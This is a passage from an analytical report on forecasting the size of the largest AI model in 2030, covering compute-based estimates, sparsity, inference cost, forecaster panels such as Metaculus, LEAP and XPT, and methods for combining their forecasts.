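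With S at 30, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would produce a model with 7.5 trillion active and 224 trillion total parameters. By the same method, the models Musk says are in training need less compute than their size suggests. A dense model with 10 trillion parameters would take 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 24 times as much as Grok 4. A model of the same total size with 30 total parameters for each active one would take 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4.

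Rising sparsity (S, the ratio of total to active parameters) accounts for a large part of recent growth in total size. S was about 4 for Grok-1 and Mixtral in 2023, 18 for DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 and 31 for Kimi K2 in 2025. It has since levelled off among the largest open models, at 33 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 27 for Kimi K3. By this method, the eightfold rise in S multiplied total size by almost three (√8), on top of the growth from compute. If S stays near 30, it will not add to growth in total size.

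*Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a forecast on the forum LessWrong, predicts that closed models will go through the same change later. It assumes that the largest model of 2026 has 8 total parameters for each active one and that its 2028 successor will have 30. On that assumption, a 15-fold increase in compute makes the model 24 times larger in two years. Greater sparsity accounts for a factor of 3.75, and growth in active parameters for the remaining 6.4. Active parameters grow by well over √15, or 3.9, because the forecast also assumes that the 2028 model will be short of data by a factor of 4.5 and therefore larger than ideal. The starting ratio of 8 is a guess, since no leading American developer publishes it. If closed models are already as sparse as Kimi K3, most of the extra growth disappears.

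### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

The scaling laws cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Compute used in this stage does not go toward a larger model, so the forecaster should subtract it from total training compute before converting compute to model size.

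Estimated model size depends on the square root of pretraining compute, so diverting a modest share to reinforcement learning changes it little. If half of the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP goes to reinforcement learning, the estimate for a dense model falls from 41 trillion parameters to 29 trillion. If 90 percent does, it falls to 13 trillion. Few developers publish this share. According to a headline on ITBear's *Grok 5迟迟未至，马斯克的10万亿参数豪赌何时兑现* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax plans to raise its share to 50 percent. Half is therefore a reasonable assumption for 2030, but only one company's plan supports it.

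Larger models also take more compute to train with reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate a great many attempts and each token takes more compute when the model has more active parameters. A developer who spends half the budget on reinforcement learning has a reason to keep the model small even if nobody outside the company ever uses it.

Reasoning at the time of use also favours smaller models. In the example above, the smaller model broke even after 96 trillion tokens. If a reasoning model writes ten times as many tokens per answer, it breaks even after a tenth as many answers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and a developer short of processors can serve more customers with a smaller model.

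Some compute never goes into a released model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the large companies spend heavily on experiments to find the best training recipe before committing to a long run. It also notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. A company's total compute can therefore grow much faster than the compute used to train its largest model, and forecasters should use only the latter to estimate that model's size.

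### Memory, speed and price

A model with 224 trillion total parameters would take up 112 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Storing the weights of one copy would take about 1,600 processors with 64 gibibytes of memory each, like those used for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 21 for Kimi K3. Processors in 2030 will have more memory, but the developer must still link many of them closely enough to pass each token between experts without delay.

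Memory also changes how sparse a model should be. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) found that total parameters had the strongest influence on loss, but that for a given total, models did better with fewer experts and more of them active. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* favours greater sparsity, but the two papers seem to disagree only because they hold different things fixed. A developer with limited compute and plenty of memory should add inactive experts, while one who has filled the available memory should use more of the parameters on each token. As models approach the memory limit, S should therefore stop rising and might fall.

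The number of active parameters determines how fast a model can generate text. At 4 bits each, 7.5 trillion active parameters take up 3.7 terabytes, which the processors must read for every token. Machines that read 20 terabytes per second, as in the earlier example, could generate only about 5 tokens per second for a user, compared with nearly 400 for Kimi K3. At 5 tokens per second, long chains of reasoning would be far too slow, so the developer would have to spread the model over much more hardware.

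Price is probably the tightest limit. A model with 7.5 trillion active parameters needs 72 times as much computation per token as Kimi K3. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Four more years at that rate would divide the cost of computation by 4.9, but each token would still cost about 15 times as much as Kimi K3's do now. If customers will pay only what they pay now, the number of active parameters can grow no faster than chip performance per dollar. Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would then grow to 0.5 trillion by 2030, and its total parameters would reach 14 trillion at the same sparsity.

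That estimate may be too low. *AI scaling* also reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so running costs seem to be falling faster than chip prices alone would suggest. A developer also doesn't have to sell access to its largest model at a low price. It could charge more for the hardest tasks or use the model mainly to train smaller ones.

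Training speed is less of an obstacle. A larger model must perform more operations one after another, which limits how much training fits into a few months. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts this limit at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more, at least 15 times the run considered here.

### A range for 2030

The forecast starts from about 10²⁷ FLOP, which *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong discussion, estimates for Anthropic's Mythos from the available hardware. About 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and three months at 40 percent of that speed comes to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Compute has to grow about 3.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP four years later. That is slightly below the recent trend, and Epoch AI judges in *AI in 2030* that the trend could feasibly continue until then.

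The three cases below assume a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, half of it used for reinforcement learning. They differ in what limits the model's size.

| Case | Active parameters | Total parameters | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: the price per token stays the same | 0.5 trillion | 14 trillion | 7 terabytes |
| Middle: size grows with the square root of pretraining compute | 1.2 trillion | 35 trillion | 18 terabytes |
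| High: developers use all the compute as efficiently as the largest open models do | 5.3 trillion | 160 trillion | 79 terabytes |

The low case starts from the size of Kimi K3 and grows it at the rate chips get cheaper. The high case applies the formula C = 120 × active × total to a training compute of 10²⁹ FLOP, with 30 total parameters for each active one. Training that model would take 3.2 quadrillion tokens, which is within the range Epoch AI expects to be available.

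The high case is closer to a ceiling than to a best guess. The same method gives 18 trillion total parameters for Mythos, based on an estimated 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is more than twice the industry estimate of 8 trillion for Mythos 5. The middle case avoids this bias by using the conversion only to estimate growth. Pretraining compute rises 77-fold, from 1.3 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ FLOP, so size rises by √77, or 8.8-fold, from the starting value of 4 trillion suggested earlier. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* gives some support for a starting value above the size of Kimi K3, because it lists 3.5 trillion parameters for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and a rumoured 10 trillion for GPT-6. However, it is not very reliable, since it attributes Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI. Starting from 10 trillion would raise the middle case to 88 trillion.

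The assumed growth rate of compute affects the estimates less than the choice of case does. If compute grew fivefold a year instead of 3.5-fold, the run would reach 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the middle and high figures would double. If it grew only 2.5-fold a year, which is how fast sales of AI computing power are rising, those two figures would halve. The low figure would not change either way, because it depends on the price of running the model.

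A reasonable forecast takes the middle case as its median and the other two as the ends of an 80 percent range. The median of 35 trillion total parameters falls between the 11 trillion and 45 trillion obtained by extrapolating past growth. The upper end is much higher than extrapolation alone would suggest, and the forecast implies about a one in five chance that the largest model of 2030 has more than 100 trillion parameters.

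## Choosing forecasters and combining their answers

The median of 35 trillion parameters for 2030 depends on guesses about which reasonable people would differ, such as how much compute developers will spend on reinforcement learning and what customers will pay per token. Organisers therefore often put such questions to a panel and combine the answers. Their choice of forecasters and method of combining can both change the result a great deal. In an example below, the same five forecasts combine to 20, 40 or 227 trillion parameters, depending on the kind of average.

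### What each kind of panel selects for

Organisers who recruit superforecasters select for good scores on past questions, most of which resolved within months or a few years. High scorers are usually good at finding past rates of change, adjusting for news and avoiding overconfidence. These skills help with a question about model size next year, but they are weaker evidence that someone can judge how long an exponential trend will last, and no evidence that the person knows the difference between total and active parameters.

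Metaculus requires its Pro Forecasters to have scored in the top 2 percent of its forecasters, to have forecast at least 75 questions that have since resolved, and to have at least a year's experience. They must also have worked across several subjects and have a history of explaining their forecasts in writing. The minimum of 75 questions limits the role of luck. If the questions are independent, chance affects the average score about a ninth as much as it affects a single score. Some luck remains because Metaculus picks from the top of a list of thousands, where people have usually been lucky as well as good. The written explanations let an organiser catch misunderstandings, such as when a forecaster starts from BaGuaLu's 174 trillion parameters even though the question excludes it.

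Anyone with an account can join a public question, so the crowd consists mostly of people who already follow the subject. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 people who joined a forecasting survey, mainly after seeing AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter. Of these, 73 percent said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15 percent had more than five years of it. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People with that view may also expect unusually large models. But some very good forecasters volunteer too. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third in the survey, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th.

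Domain experts have knowledge that a good forecasting record cannot replace. A machine-learning researcher in 2022 could have known that Chinchilla gave developers a reason to build smaller models, while a generalist might have kept extending the old trend. However, many experts have never had their forecasts scored, so an organiser cannot tell which of them are overconfident. Experts who work for a developer may know the size of its next model but be unable to reveal it, or they may trust its plans too much.

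Organisers can now also ask AI systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots were close to the accuracy of the Metaculus community but still behind the Pros. On ForecastBench, a separate forecasting test, the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd in the year to October 2025 as AI systems overtook them. An AI system can answer thousands of questions cheaply, but copies of the same model share most of their mistakes, so repeated answers from one model are not independent opinions.

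### Two mixed panels

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, puts several of these groups side by side. It runs monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives its aim as finding out what each group believes about AI's future and why. LEAP (2025) lists these respondents for the survey that ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025:

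| Group | Respondents | Share of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 63 | 23% |
| Industry professionals | 57 | 21% |
| Economists | 60 | 22% |
| Research staff at policy think tanks | 97 | 35% |
| Superforecasters | 58 | — |
| General public | 1,022 | — |

Of the 277 experts, 157 are economists or policy researchers and 120 are computer scientists or industry professionals. If every forecast of model size from one group were higher than every forecast from the other, the median forecast would come from an economist or policy researcher. That may be fine for a question about AI and employment, but for a question about parameters, an organiser should also report the computer scientists' median.

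Even a single group's median can hide large differences among its members. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's median forecasts for AI research were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by 2030.

The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a nonprofit, combines experienced forecasters, including superforecasters from the Good Judgment Project, with finance professionals, according to UnHerd's *Swift Superforecasters*. The Centre planned to forecast trends from Our World in Data and explain its reasoning. By July 2022 it had received $2 million from the Future Fund. Finance professionals could help forecast model size, since the size of a training run depends on how much investors will pay for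 it and what return they expect.

*Global coal consumption will defy expectations* shows how the Centre works, though on another subject. The Centre's forecasters gave a median of 1,508 million tonnes for India's coal use in 2026, a third more than the International Energy Agency's 1,129 million, and a 99 percent chance that use would exceed the agency's figure. The Centre could state that probability because it had collected a full range of outcomes from each forecaster and combined the ranges. For China, one forecaster calculated that the agency's past forecasts had erred by about 2.8 percentage points a year. Correcting the agency's latest figure for this error raised it from 4,535 million to 5,022 million tonnes.

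The Centre argues that field experts without forecasting training tend to predict the outcome they would prefer, in this case low emissions. It also uses this claim to justify its own panel, and a high forecast for coal does not prove the claim. Correcting for past errors is easier to defend because anyone can check the agency's record, but it works only if the errors continue. A forecaster who in 2022 corrected for earlier underestimates of model size would have made the tenfold-a-year forecast even worse.

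### The Our World in Data tournament

In 2022 Metaculus used a grant from the FTX Future Fund to forecast 30 of Our World in Data's measures of human progress, from world population to nuclear stockpiles. Forecasters gave values for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Nearly 20 Pros forecast in a private space, with at least ten answering each of their 20 questions. The public tournament was open to over 2,000 people but averaged only 19 forecasters per question. The project therefore compared two small groups chosen in different ways.

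The question closest to model size was Metaculus' *Greatest computation used in AI training* (2022), which opened on 12 October 2022. It asked for the highest estimated training compute of any large AI training run by each of the five dates. These are the combined forecasts from early 2023, which GPT-5.5 extracted from the tables in the tournament report of Metaculus when a forum user asked it to check the results:

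| Year | Pros (FLOP) | Public (FLOP) | Largest known run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | about 5 × 10²⁵ (Gemini Ultra) |
| 2025 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | about 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |

For 2023, the Pros thought it likely but not certain that someone would release a model larger than Minerva, Google's language model for mathematics. They noted that model size had jumped between 2020 and 2022 and expected the next big model to bring another jump. They also discussed the cost of chips and energy. They expected GPT-4 by the end of the year but had no details of its compute. Epoch AI later estimated its compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above both groups' forecasts, and Google's Gemini Ultra exceeded that figure in December.

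For 2025, the Pros saw no sign of growth slowing and expected compute to grow 2.3-fold a year, doubling about every 10 months. The extracted figures are consistent with this, implying a doubling every 11 months for the Pros and every 10 months for the public. The Pros also considered a major slowdown if training became hard to scale, and a sudden acceleration if AI systems began to improve themselves.

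The Pros' compute forecast for 2025 was too low by a factor of 17, and the public's by a factor of nearly 8. Most of the Pros' error had arisen by the end of 2023, when their forecast was already too low by a factor of almost 8. Compute then grew tenfold in two years instead of the 4.5-fold they had expected, which added another factor of 2.2. Converting the 2025 forecasts into the size of a dense model, with N = √(C/120), gives 0.5 trillion parameters for the Pros and 0.7 trillion for the public, compared with 2 trillion from Grok 4's compute. The square root reduces the errors to factors of about 4 and 3.

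This comparison does not show that the public were better forecasters than the Pros. Metaculus took a simple median of the Pros' answers but combined the public's with a formula that gives more weight to accurate forecasters, so the two figures differ in method as well as in who forecast. The public also gave the higher figure for the speed of the fastest supercomputer in 2025, but on that question the higher figure was less accurate. The public forecast 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and the Pros 4.1 × 10¹⁸, while the fastest machine reached 1.8 × 10¹⁸.

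Metaculus's written summary for 2032 gives the Pros' reasons but no figure. They expected investment in AI to remain very high, but they also thought developers might run short of data or learn to use compute more efficiently. Several expected growth to slow after 15 to 20 years because of physical limits and diminishing returns. The forecasters also expected growth in training compute to fall to the rate at which processors get cheaper, starting between 2025 and 2040.

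The forecast depends heavily on the date of that change. If compute kept doubling every ten months from the Pros' figure for 2025, it would reach 9.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2032. If growth slowed in 2025 to 1.35-fold a year, one Pro's estimate of how fast processors were improving for their price, compute would reach only 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2032. Grok 4 passed that level in 2025. Both figures are consistent with the Pros' reasons, although the higher is 41 times the lower.

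### Asking for a range

An organiser who asks only for a best guess cannot tell a confident forecaster from an unsure one. Organisers therefore usually ask for the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, which mark the ends of the interquartile range.

Metaculus asked forecasters *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model...?*, a question covering models trained before 2030. In December 2024, the combined median of 50 forecasters was 2.1 quadrillion parameters, with a 25th percentile of 370 trillion and a 75th of 15.8 quadrillion. They gave a 6.5 percent chance to an answer above 1 quintillion, the top of the scale. A later snapshot, which Metaculus displayed beside Barnett's question about 100 trillion parameters, shows a median of 1.0 quadrillion. Only one more person had joined by then, so the fall came mostly from revised answers or from the extra weight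 Metaculus gives to recent ones.

One Pro in the Our World in Data tournament explained how they turned growth rates into percentiles for supercomputer speed. They based the median on the average growth since 2011, 1.53-fold a year, and the 75th percentile on the average since 1993, 1.74-fold. For the later dates, the 25th percentile corresponded to 1.3-fold growth. Starting from 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, these rates give a 25th percentile of 1.5 × 10¹⁹ for 2032, a median of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, and a 75th percentile of 2.8 × 10²⁰, about 18 times the 25th.

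The same approach works for model size. A forecaster who starts from Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters and considers growth of 1.2-fold, 1.7-fold and 2.5-fold a year would give percentiles of 6, 23 and 109 trillion for 2030. A growth rate is easier to check for plausibility than a figure like 109 trillion parameters, and an organiser can see at once if someone has assumed faster growth than any in the past.

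A forecast can include scenarios that depart from the main trend. Another Pro added a separate, much lower component to the supercomputer forecast for 2032 to allow for an economic crisis or an invasion of Taiwan that cut off the supply of chips. A forecaster of model size could likewise give an 85 percent chance to continued growth and 15 percent to a chip shortage, estimate the size in each case, and combine the two estimates.

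A question's wording can make its answers easy to misread. One LEAP question asks what percentage of panelists will choose each of several scenarios in December 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the answers are not probabilities. Two respondents who think 30 percent of the panel will choose the slow scenario would both answer 30, even if one is 51 percent sure and the other 99 percent sure. The objection is fair, because a reader could easily mistake that 30 for the probability of slow progress. Asking for percentiles of the panel's vote would show how sure each respondent was, but an organiser who wants the probability of slow progress should ask for it directly.

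A question's units and the limits of its scale can also distort forecasts. If a question counts parameters in billions, a forecaster who means 20 trillion has to type 20,000. Typing 20 by mistake would predict a model smaller than the one OpenAI released in 2020. A scale that is too short forces forecasters to bunch their answers at its end. In the tournament's question about world poverty in 2122, the Pros put a 44 percent chance on values below the bottom of the scale, so the chart showed a misleadingly narrow range.

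Rewards affect how much care forecasters take. The tournament offered $8,000 in prizes for accuracy on the 2023 questions and another $8,000 for 2025. For 2032 and later, it instead offered $4,000 for good comments, which is sensible when nobody can score a forecast for ten years. The compute forecasters therefore had a financial incentive to be accurate about 2025 but not about 2032.

### Independent answers and discussion

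Combining forecasts helps because people make different mistakes, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. It helps much less when everyone makes the same mistake. If ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones, then the average of n equally good forecasters is as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

fully independent ones. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 3.6 independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 1.8, and even a thousand of them would be worth only 2.

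Discussion tends to raise this correlation. Metaculus found that the most common behaviour in the tournament, especially among the Pros, was to read other forecasters' comments and revise predictions in response. Sometimes the group converged, and one forecaster described the resulting numbers for nuclear weapons as "very close to the consensus" for 2023 and 2025. If forecasters saw that consensus before giving their first answers, nobody can recover what they would have said on their own.

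The comments also contained useful facts. One forecaster pointed out that new supercomputers often take months to reach full speed, and another lowered a forecast for 2023 as a result. If discussion raised the correlation among ten forecasters' errors from 0.2 to 0.5, each person's typical error would have to fall by almost 30 percent for their average to stay as accurate. Learning a fact that most of them had missed could easily reduce errors that much, but learning only that the others had forecast lower numbers probably would not.

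A good procedure combines private forecasts with group discussion. Each forecaster first submits percentiles privately, along with the reasons for them. The organiser then shows everyone the answers without names, the group discusses them, and each member privately submits a second set. If someone forecasts 1,000 trillion parameters because they count BaGuaLu, and the discussion reveals that the rules exclude it, their second forecast should be much lower. If someone else drops from 100 trillion to 40 trillion and gives no reason except that the others were lower, the organiser has learned nothing new about model size and should be wary of treating the narrower range of forecasts as a sign of greater knowledge. Publishing both sets lets readers see how much of the agreement existed before the discussion.

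### Combining the answers

Suppose five forecasters give medians of 5, 10, 20, 100 and 1,000 trillion parameters for the largest model of 2030. Three common averages give very different results:

- The median is the middle answer, 20 trillion.
- The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the answers. The product is 10⁸, so the mean is 10^1.6, or about 40 trillion. This is the same as averaging the logarithms and converting back.
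- The arithmetic mean is the sum, 1,135 trillion, divided by five, which gives 227 trillion.

The next table shows what happens if two more people forecast 1,000 trillion, or if the highest of the original five forecasters raises their answer to 100,000 trillion:

| Forecasts (trillion parameters) | Median | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 20, 100, 1,000 | 20 | 40 | 227 |
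| 5, 10, 20, 100, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 448 |
| 5, 10, 20, 100, 100,000 | 20 | 100 | 20,027 |

Adding the two extra forecasters multiplies the median by five, a larger increase than in either of the other averages. Despite its reputation for stability, the median is stable only when an extreme answer becomes more extreme. It depends on how many people are on each side, so two friends who share a view of exponential growth can move the median of a small panel a long way by joining it together.

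The median is the best choice for an open crowd in which some members may have misread the question or mistyped a number. The geometric mean suits a small panel whose members have all explained their answers. Errors in model size are usually ratios, and the geometric mean weights each person's ratio equally. However, it is sensitive to typing errors in either direction. If one of five forecasters leaves out a factor of 1,000, the geometric mean falls by a factor of about four.

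The arithmetic mean is rarely a good central forecast of size, since the highest of the five answers makes up 88 percent of the sum. It is useful when a cost rises in proportion to size. If a company has promised to pay for whatever memory the largest model needs, and considers the five forecasts equally likely, its expected bill is for 227 trillion parameters, even though four of the five outcomes would cost less than half as much. In real forecasts, the mean can be far above the median. The 6.5 percent chance of more than 1 quintillion parameters in the Metaculus question is enough on its own to put the expected size above 65 quadrillion, 31 times the median.

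To calculate the chance that the largest model will pass 100 trillion parameters, the organiser needs each forecaster's full range, because none of these averages gives that chance. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, describes combining such ranges in a mixture, which averages the probabilities that the forecasters give to each outcome. If three people put the chance of passing 100 trillion at 5, 20 and 65 percent, the mixture gives 30 percent.

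A mixture also preserves disagreement that averaging percentiles would hide. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 10 trillion and a 90 percent range of 4 to 25 trillion, while another has a median of 1,000 trillion and a range of 400 to 2,500 trillion. The geometric means of their percentiles give a median of 100 trillion and a 90 percent range of 40 to 250 trillion. Yet each forecaster gives that range less than a 5 percent chance, so a mixture does too. The mixture is the better summary if the two disagree about whether growth will continue, because one of them is probably roughly right and the truth is unlikely to be halfway between. Averaging percentiles makes more sense if both are making noisy estimates of the same trend.

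Organisers can also give some forecasters more weight. The formula Metaculus used for the public tournament weights and adjusts forecasts according to each person's record. On yes-or-no questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary community forecast. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. This tiny gain does not show whether weighting would help with numerical questions several years ahead, where most forecasters have little record to weight.

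When groups of forecasters differ in size, a median taken over everyone favours the larger group. Suppose LEAP's 58 superforecasters had a median of 10 trillion parameters and its 277 experts had a median of 100 trillion. The median of all 335 forecasts would lie close to the experts' figure only because LEAP recruited more experts. The geometric mean of the two medians, which weights the groups equally, would be about 32 trillion. Neither method accounts for how accurate each group is, so the organiser should publish both groups' medians along with any combined figure.

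### How small expert samples mislead

Panels often contain very few people who know the subject. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 contest between experts and superforecasters, only five to seven AI experts answered each of the AI questions used in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. The analysis therefore pooled the answers of all the experts, 14 to 19 per question. Only about two-thirds of them specialized in AI or in existential risk generally, so the "expert" median partly reflected the views of people from other fields.

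Five answers can establish little about what AI experts as a whole expect. If an organiser picks five AI experts at random, each one's forecast is equally likely to be above or below the median forecast of all AI experts. The chance that all five fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in 16, so the organiser can be 94 percent confident that the median lies between the lowest and highest of the five answers. For the forecasts above, that range is 5 to 1,000 trillion parameters, so reporting that "experts expect 20 trillion" would be very misleading.

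More answers narrow the interval, though slowly. At a similar level of confidence, the interval for 19 experts runs from the 6th-lowest answer to the 14th. For LEAP's 63 computer scientists, it runs from the 24th to the 40th, roughly the middle quarter of the group. These calculations assume a random sample, which a panel of volunteers is not. If people who expect rapid growth are more likely to join, enlarging the panel narrows the interval without bringing it closer to the opinion of the field.

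One person leaving can also change a small panel's median substantially. If the forecaster who said 5 trillion drops out of the group of five, the two middle answers become 20 and 100 trillion. Taking their geometric mean raises the median from 20 trillion to about 45 trillion, even though nobody has changed their forecast. Before reporting that experts now expect larger models, an organiser who repeats a survey should compare the answers of the people who took part both times, which a panel like LEAP makes possible.

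## Why forecasters disagree about continued exponential growth

Since June 2020, Metaculus has asked forecasters how many parameters the largest model trained before 2030 will have. In November 2025 their combined median was about 1 quadrillion, far above the 35 trillion projected from training compute. Even their 25th percentile, 190 trillion, was above the top of the compute-based range, 160 trillion.

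### The Metaculus forecast

Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained...?* (2020) opened a week after OpenAI presented GPT-3. Metaculus showed the first set of figures below on that question. The later figures appeared beside RyanBeck's question about GPT-4 and Barnett's question about 100 trillion parameters.

| Date | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Forecasters |
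|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 370 trillion | 2.1 quadrillion | 15.8 quadrillion | 50 |
| October 2025 | 196 trillion | 1.14 quadrillion | 8.7 quadrillion | 51 |
| November 2025 | 190 trillion | 1.01 quadrillion | 7.0 quadrillion | 51 |

The median halved in less than a year, while the 75th percentile stayed roughly 40 times the 25th. Metaculus takes these percentiles from a single distribution that combines everyone's answers, so its width reflects each forecaster's uncertainty as well as disagreement among forecasters.

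A quadrillion parameters is less than six times 174 trillion, the size that BaGuaLu's developers said their training system could handle, and 200 times the size of a frontier model with 5 trillion. Reaching a quadrillion in the four years from the end of 2025 would require growth of about 1.5-fold a year from the BaGuaLu figure, or about 3.8-fold a year from the frontier model.

Two forecasters could therefore agree about growth and still give forecasts at opposite ends of the range. Suppose both expect size to grow 2.5-fold a year for four years, or 39-fold in all. Starting from 174 trillion parameters gives 6.8 quadrillion, and starting from 5 trillion gives 195 trillion. These are almost exactly the 75th and 25th percentiles. Metaculus doesn't ask forecasters what starting size they assume, so nobody can say how much of the range comes from different starting sizes. At least some forecasters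 must have rejected BaGuaLu, because anyone who accepts it believes that a model with 174 trillion parameters already exists, yet a quarter of the combined probability lies below 190 trillion.

The wording of a question can influence which starting point forecasters choose. Manifold's *How many parameters will the cutting edge foundation model have in 2030?* largely excludes models built only to demonstrate a training system. Its highest option is "more than 1 quadrillion", so the Metaculus median would fall just inside the top bracket.

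### Starting size, growth rate and stopping date

Most forecasts of size can be written as

N = N₀ × gᵏ

where N₀ is the starting size, g the annual growth factor and k the number of years that growth lasts before it stops or the target date arrives. Forecasters can disagree about any of the three.

If two forecasters expect the same growth but start from 2 and 10 trillion parameters, their forecasts differ fivefold. Over three years, doubling annually multiplies size by 8 and fivefold annual growth multiplies it by 125, a difference of about sixteenfold. If both forecasters expect fivefold annual growth but one expects it to stop after the first year, their three-year multipliers are 5 and 125, which differ 25-fold.

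| Growth | Starting from 2 trillion | Starting from 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold a year, stopping after one year | 4 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Twofold a year for three years | 16 trillion | 80 trillion |
| Fivefold a year, stopping after one year | 10 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Fivefold a year for three years | 250 trillion | 1,250 trillion |

The highest forecast is about 310 times the lowest. Multiplying the separate differences (5, 16 and 25) gives almost 2,000, which overstates the gap because an early stop matters less when growth is slow. At twofold growth, stopping after one year lowers the forecast only fourfold. One fair way to divide the factor of 310 among the three differences is to change the growth rate and the stopping date in both possible orders and take the geometric mean of each one's effects. The stopping date then accounts for a factor of 10, the growth rate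 for 6.25 and the starting size for 5.

A final forecast alone can mislead readers about what the forecaster believes. In the table, a person who starts at 2 trillion and expects steady doubling forecasts 16 trillion parameters, while a person who expects fivefold growth that soon ends forecasts only 10 trillion. An organiser who asks each panellist for all three numbers can substitute one person's starting size into another's forecast and see how much the difference between their forecasts shrinks.

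*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* replaced some of the default inputs in Epoch AI's model of when AI will transform the economy with forecasts from superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). This moved the median date from 2036 to 2065. Most of the change came from slower growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency, while the estimate of current spending hardly mattered. This is expected over several decades, because an error in the growth rate compounds and eventually outweighs an error in the starting value. Over three or four years, the starting value matters much more.

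The three-part formula doesn't account well for growth that pauses and resumes. Published sizes stayed near 1 trillion parameters for about three years before Kimi K3 reached 2.8 trillion. A forecaster who thought in 2024 that growth had stopped would have been right until that model appeared.

### The tournament's question about spending

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants worked in teams and were rewarded both for their own accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They forecast how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. This spending affects model size only through the compute it buys.

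Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the answers with an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Hadshar reports that 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three questions relevant to Cotra's forecast, as did 14 to 21 experts, most of whom did not specialise in AI. The median forecast for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. The experts started much higher than the superforecasters but lowered their forecasts substantially during the discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly.

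A commenter on Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* (2023) noted that the superforecasters' median forecast of spending in 2030 was only $100 million, with a typical 95th percentile of $250 million. Hadshar calculated that their medians for 2024 and 2050 implied a doubling of spending every 8.4 years, which puts the 2050 figure at about $300 million. The forecasts therefore imply that spending grows 19 percent a year until 2030 and less than 6 percent a year afterwards.

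Hadshar also gives a range for the superforecasters' growth rate, from 6.4 to 11 percent a year. This range is narrower than their real uncertainty because it joins the low forecast for 2024 to the low forecast for 2050, and the high forecast for 2024 to the high forecast for 2050. A forecaster who thinks spending could be as low as $10 million in 2024 and as high as $1 billion in 2050, roughly the ends of the forecast ranges for those years, is allowing for growth of 19 percent a year.

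In 2020, Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, with spending doubling every 2.5 years after that. Cotra started from what companies could afford. The richest had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and could borrow against market values about ten times as large. Cotra reasoned that a company might spend $100 billion on the final training run by 2040 if it believed it could build a transformative model. Spending would then grow more slowly until it reached about 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP, roughly the share the United States spent on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

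Most of the tournament's low forecasters started with the cost of current models and applied a modest multiplier. At the growth rate Hadshar inferred, their largest training run of 2040 would cost about $130 million, while Cotra's figure is 760 times as high. The forecasts for 2024 and 2025 already differed by a factor of 29, and different growth rates afterwards account for the remaining factor of 27.

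### What the teams argued

Hadshar quotes the teams' written arguments for low spending, which began with recent costs. One team thought the cost of training had been "stuck" at about $10 million for years, since Google's PaLM cost about as much as AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017. Another pointed out that if the old trend had continued, the largest experiment of 2021 would have cost at least $200 million, but GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. A third noted that Meta and Google were cutting costs.

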